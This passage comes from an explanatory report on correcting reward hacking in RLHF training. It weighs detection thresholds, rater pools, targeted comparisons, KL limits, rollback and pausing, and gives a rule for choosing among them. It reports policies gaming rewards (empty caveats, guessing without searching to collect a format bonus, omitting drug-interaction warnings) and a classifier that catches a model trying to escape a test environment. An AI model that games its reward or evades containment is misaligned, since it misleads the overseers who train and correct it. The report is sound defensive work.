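| Retraining the reward model | 4 → 2 days | 59.1 days | 0.9 |
| All five | 70 → 35 days | 30 days | 30 |

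Halving the last three delays together saves four and a half days, less than a third of what halving the noticing delay alone saves. Even if no steps overlapped, collecting comparisons twice as fast would save only four days out of 70. A developer who halved every delay would still need about 29 times the 25 hours the policy takes to reach onset.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Part of the delay in noticing comes after the first warning, while people decide whether it matters. This happened with OpenAI's goblins and with the correct flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed. A developer can shorten this part by deciding in advance how large a change triggers an investigation, who investigates and whether training stops in the meantime.

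OpenAI might have agreed, for example, to investigate any word whose use more than doubled after a release. That rule would have flagged "goblin", which rose by 175%, but not "gremlin", which rose by 52%. It would presumably also have flagged many harmless words, such as the name of a newly elected politician.

The main drawback is false alarms. In the earlier example, an AI judge flags about 500 of every 10,000 rollouts when there is no exploit, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the developer investigates whenever the count passes 565, three standard deviations above normal, about one check in 740 will trigger an investigation by chance. A developer that checks 20 behaviours ten times a day each would have a false alarm roughly every four days. Raising the threshold to 587, four standard deviations above normal, would reduce that to about two a year. The exploit would have to reach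 about 1.2% of rollouts to cross the higher threshold, compared with 0.9% for the lower one, so the stricter rule would delay the warning very little (all calculated).

No company has published a test of such thresholds on guideline faults, but Anthropic has adopted something similar for containment. When its classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, without anyone having to argue for stopping the model first.

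Thresholds don't help with behaviour that nobody is counting. They could halve the delay in noticing a problem only where much of that delay comes after the first warning, as it seems to have with GPT-4o.

### A standing pool of raters

A developer can keep a group of raters on call and test them regularly, instead of booking people for each revision. This shortens rater training and removes the wait for raters to become available. It may save even more time in rewriting the guidelines, because the developer can pilot a draft the same day.

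If the pool cuts piloting from seven days to two, retraining from seven to three and collecting comparisons from eight to six (all assumed figures), correction takes about 52 days instead of 60. Piloting accounts for five of the eight days saved, since no other step runs at the same time.

No company has published what a standing pool of raters costs or how much time it saves. As a rough guide, 50 raters who each spend two hours a week on practice and tests use 5,200 hours a year. With six revisions a year, that is about 870 hours per revision, twice as many as it takes to label 5,000 comparisons. The developer would also need to give these raters other work, or they would probably leave.

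A permanent pool gives the developer a record of how reliable each rater is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that use such differences to choose whom to ask. They commonly give each rater j a number, β_j, which can enter the usual formula like this:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β_j × (score of A − score of B)))

If A is one point better, a rater with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 62% of the time. The developer could send the hardest pairs to the first rater. But if the scores come from comparisons made under faulty guidelines, a high β may only mean that the rater follows those guidelines consistently. Long-serving raters may also find the old rule harder to unlearn, so the developer should test them on new pairs before relying on them.

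### Small batches aimed at the exploit

Once the developer knows what the exploit looks like, raters can judge pairs that differ only in that feature. This shortens collection and may also keep old comparisons from outweighing new ones.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that keeps a faulty reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method looks for situations where the reward is wrong and collects preferences about those. It needed substantially fewer preferences than methods that learned a reward from scratch. People had designed the faulty rewards by hand, so this is only indirect support for repairing a reward model.

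Applied to the caveats, the idea would work roughly as follows. The old reward model gives an empty caveat a bonus of one point. Under the new guidelines, raters choose the response with the caveat 20% of the time, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4. The developer therefore subtracts 2.4 points from any response with an empty caveat. With n aimed comparisons, the standard error of the estimated score is about

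1 / √(n × 0.2 × 0.8)

For 500 comparisons that is 0.11, so the true value probably lies within about 0.2 points of the estimate. Fifty raters could make 500 comparisons in 50 minutes.

The correction requires a detector that finds empty caveats in every rollout, and the policy may learn to write ones that the detector misses. If raters see only caveat pairs, their ratings can't show whether the new rule has changed their other choices, so the batch also needs some ordinary pairs. If aimed batches cut collection from eight days to two, which is an assumed saving, the total falls by about three days.

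### Choosing the most informative comparisons

Active selection is useful when the developer doesn't know where the reward model is wrong. An algorithm looks for the pairs whose ratings would improve the reward model most, and raters judge only those.

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which matched the results of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Its 9-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A group of 100 small networks attached to the reward model then predicted which response in each possible pair would win, and the algorithm picked the pair on which these predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the policy's responses included "positive" and "Neutral", and the algorithm chose that pair.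 It ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair because they mean the same thing.

At five minutes per comparison, 50 raters would need about 56 working days to complete 200,000 comparisons and 5.6 days to complete 20,000 (calculated). But cutting the corrective batch of 5,000 by the same factor of ten would save only a little more than one day.

A larger reward model, trained on people's choices, simulated the raters in this experiment. Selection accounts for only part of the gain, since a version that picked pairs at random but updated the reward model and policy continuously also did much better than ordinary RLHF. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold gain with a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

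In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report comparable or better results with as little as a sixth of the usual data. They favoured pairs in which one response seemed likely to be much better than the other. A language model made the judgements in their experiments too.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with online DPO, and found it hardly better than choosing pairs at random. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. The extra time matters a lot when an AI judge labels the pairs at once, but it might matter less when the developer has to wait a day for raters anyway. Selection did protect one small model from losing general ability in some runs. The paper tested only one selection method, so its result doesn't rule out the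 gains that DeepMind reports.

There is less evidence from real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a test with crowdsourced human labels, on control tasks rather than language tasks, in which no active method beat its random counterpart.

Selecting pairs by the reward model's uncertainty may miss a rater blind spot. A reward model trained on thousands of votes for caveats will predict with high confidence that the response with caveats wins. Asghari and colleagues explain that their algorithm treats a pair as adding little information when one response is already predicted very likely to win, so it might pass over the pairs that would expose the fault. A developer who already knows about the problem with caveats should choose the pairs directly.

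### Overlapping the steps

Asghari and colleagues updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices instead of waiting for a full batch. Fifty human raters could supply 64 choices in about six and a half minutes (calculated), so the reward could begin to change soon after they started.

In the central case, though, perfect overlap would save only one more day, because the three overlapping steps take nine days and the longest takes eight by itself.

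Continuous updating requires raters to be available all the time, which is expensive. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this as the reason developers send comparisons to people in batches. Continuous updating also leaves less time for checks, so if raters misunderstand a new rule, the policy may learn their mistake within hours.

Continuous updating could still help a great deal with reward-model errors. Raters who keep judging the current policy's responses will mark down behaviour they dislike, and the reward model can learn from those ratings before anyone has identified a fault. Much of the 30-day noticing delay would then no longer matter. Continuous updating would not help with a rater blind spot.

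### Stopping early and limiting drift

These measures can't shorten the human side to nearly 25 hours, so the developer also has to consider slowing the policy. The simplest way is early stopping, which means ending the run before the exploit becomes common and keeping what the policy has learned so far.

A developer can plan when to stop training if the exploit is already known. Deng and colleagues use their simulator to predict the median step of onset, when half of a run's responses show the exploit, and the step by which a fifth of runs will have reached onset. If the second prediction is right, stopping at that step ends four runs in five before onset. The ten small runs used to train the simulator took about 133 processor-hours, less than three full runs of the larger model. But someone has to know the exploit well enough to write a detector, so this works best for one that has appeared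 before.

Developers can also limit KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve suggests that a cautious limit gives up fairly little true reward. With the earlier invented values, the true reward peaks at a divergence of about 20. A limit of 5 keeps 85% of the peak gain, while letting the policy drift to 60 leaves only 78% of it (calculated). Their curve describes reward-model errors, so developers can't use it to decide where to set the limit for a rater blind spot.

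A limit on total drift gives little protection against a habit that is already common. If a share p of responses has the habit at the start, the smallest KL divergence at which half can have it is:

½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p))

This is only 0.5 for a habit that starts in 10% of responses and 1.6 for one that starts in 1%. Anthropic's 2022 policies moved about 25, so a limit tight enough to keep caveats below half of responses could also prevent most of the useful learning.

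Many developers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, which mainly delays exploits. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web. The entropy of its output, which measures how unpredictable the output is, rose from 0.72 to 1.12, but only to 0.94 when they added a small KL penalty. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. Because that average follows the policy, the penalty can slow an exploit but sets no final limit on it. Deng and colleagues varied the penalty in some of their runs but don't report its separate effect on when exploits begin.

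### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Once the exploit has spread, it is too late for early stopping, but the developer can return to a checkpoint from before it spread, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint also erases everything else the policy learned after it. Asghari and colleagues considered this option when continuous RLHF improved their policy for a while and then made it much worse. Adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal prevented the decline and gave better results than either using a checkpoint from before it or lowering the learning rate. Their problem was unstable training, and no such constant will fix guidelines that reward the wrong thing. But their result suggests looking for a less drastic repair before discarding several days of work.

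### Putting the learned reward last

A developer can limit both the exploit and the amount of training lost in a rollback by training against the learned reward last, and only briefly. Chang and colleagues at Amazon did this in Rufus-Air, their September 2026 training recipe for an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model first learned from example responses, then went through six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. RLHF was the eighth and last stage because the team considered its reward the easiest to exploit.

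They used an existing open reward model and subtracted points from overlong responses. They released the version from iteration 29. If an iteration means one batch of 768 prompts with five responses each, the policy had by then generated about 111,000 responses and gone through 58 updates (calculated).

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
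| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The short stage was enough to improve open-ended answers with little effect on the other monitored abilities. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, though, so some of the improvement could be an approval exploit that works on both the judge and the reward model. The choice of prompts also mattered, because in earlier trials one set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, and another damaged scientific reasoning.

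Chang and colleagues report that this order worked but don't claim it is the best one. It also doesn't prevent exploits in earlier stages. While the policy was learning to search, it received a bonus for putting its answer in the required format. It collected the bonus by guessing without searching, and they had to remove the bonus. A stage of 58 updates is long enough for some exploits to develop. In Prime Intellect's test, the share of stories containing a particular word rose from 8% to half in 11 steps.

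Running RLHF last may be most useful after someone finds a fault. If the fault is in the learned reward, the developer can keep the results of the earlier stages and repeat only RLHF. Learning from examples took Amazon about 13 days on 512 processors, while RLHF used 64, plus one more machine for the reward model. If each RLHF iteration takes 15 minutes, which is an assumed speed, 29 iterations take about seven hours.

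### Stopping altogether

Even leading developers can pause training, and two paused part of theirs in 2026. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios (August 2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Both companies were responding to security and containment incidents, not to faults in rater guidelines, so these pauses don't show whether either would stop a run over something like empty caveats.

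A developer might also stop only the affected stage and keep training on tasks with other rewards.

### A rule for choosing

To choose between these options, the developer first sets a limit on how common the exploit may become, which should be lower the more harm it does. It then estimates how long the exploit will take to reach that limit. If the odds of a response showing the exploit keep doubling at a steady pace,

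time left = doubling time × log₂(odds at the limit / odds now)

where the odds are the share of responses with the exploit divided by the share without it. The developer compares the time left with two others, the remaining correction time and the time needed for a patch. A patch is a temporary change to the reward, such as a penalty for responses in which a detector finds the exploit.

| Situation | Decision |
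|---|---|
| The corrected reward will arrive before the exploit reaches the limit | continue, and keep measuring |
| It will arrive too late, but a patch will be ready in time | patch |
| The exploit has passed the limit, and the developer has a patch and a clean checkpoint | roll back, then resume with the patch |
| No patch will be ready in time, or any further exploitation could do serious harm | stop training on this reward |

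In the caveat case, suppose the developer gets an alert when the share of answers to settled questions with an empty caveat reaches an agreed threshold of 15%. Empty caveats are annoying but do little harm before release, so the developer sets the limit at 30%. The odds of an empty caveat double about every eight hours, which matches the central estimate for a habit that starts at 10% and reaches half in 25 hours. That leaves about ten hours between the alert and the limit.

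The corrected reward is still 30 days away, so the developer can't keep training until it arrives. A patch based on 500 targeted comparisons and an AI judge that detects empty caveats might take two days (assumed), which is also too long to keep training without a fix. The developer should therefore pause this stage for two days and resume with the patch. On 224 processors, the pause would leave about 11,000 processor-hours idle, compared with 161,000 if the developer waited for the full correction (calculated).

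If nobody notices for three days, about 98% of these answers will have empty caveats. In that case, the developer should prepare the patch and then resume training from a checkpoint saved before the rise. If the odds were doubling only every four weeks, the share would take about 36 days to grow from 15% to 30%, and training could continue while people revised the guidelines.

Whichever option it chooses, the developer should keep counting useful caveats, since a crude penalty could remove those too. It also needs a second detector that is not used in the reward, because the policy may learn to evade the first. Anthropic had a similar concern when it added its new classifier to training environments, so it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

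The decision changes if the exploit is dangerous. Suppose raters prefer short medical answers, and the policy learns to leave out warnings about harmful drug combinations. The acceptable share of such answers is close to zero, so the developer should stop at the first confirmed case and withhold the model until the reward has changed and doctors have checked its answers.
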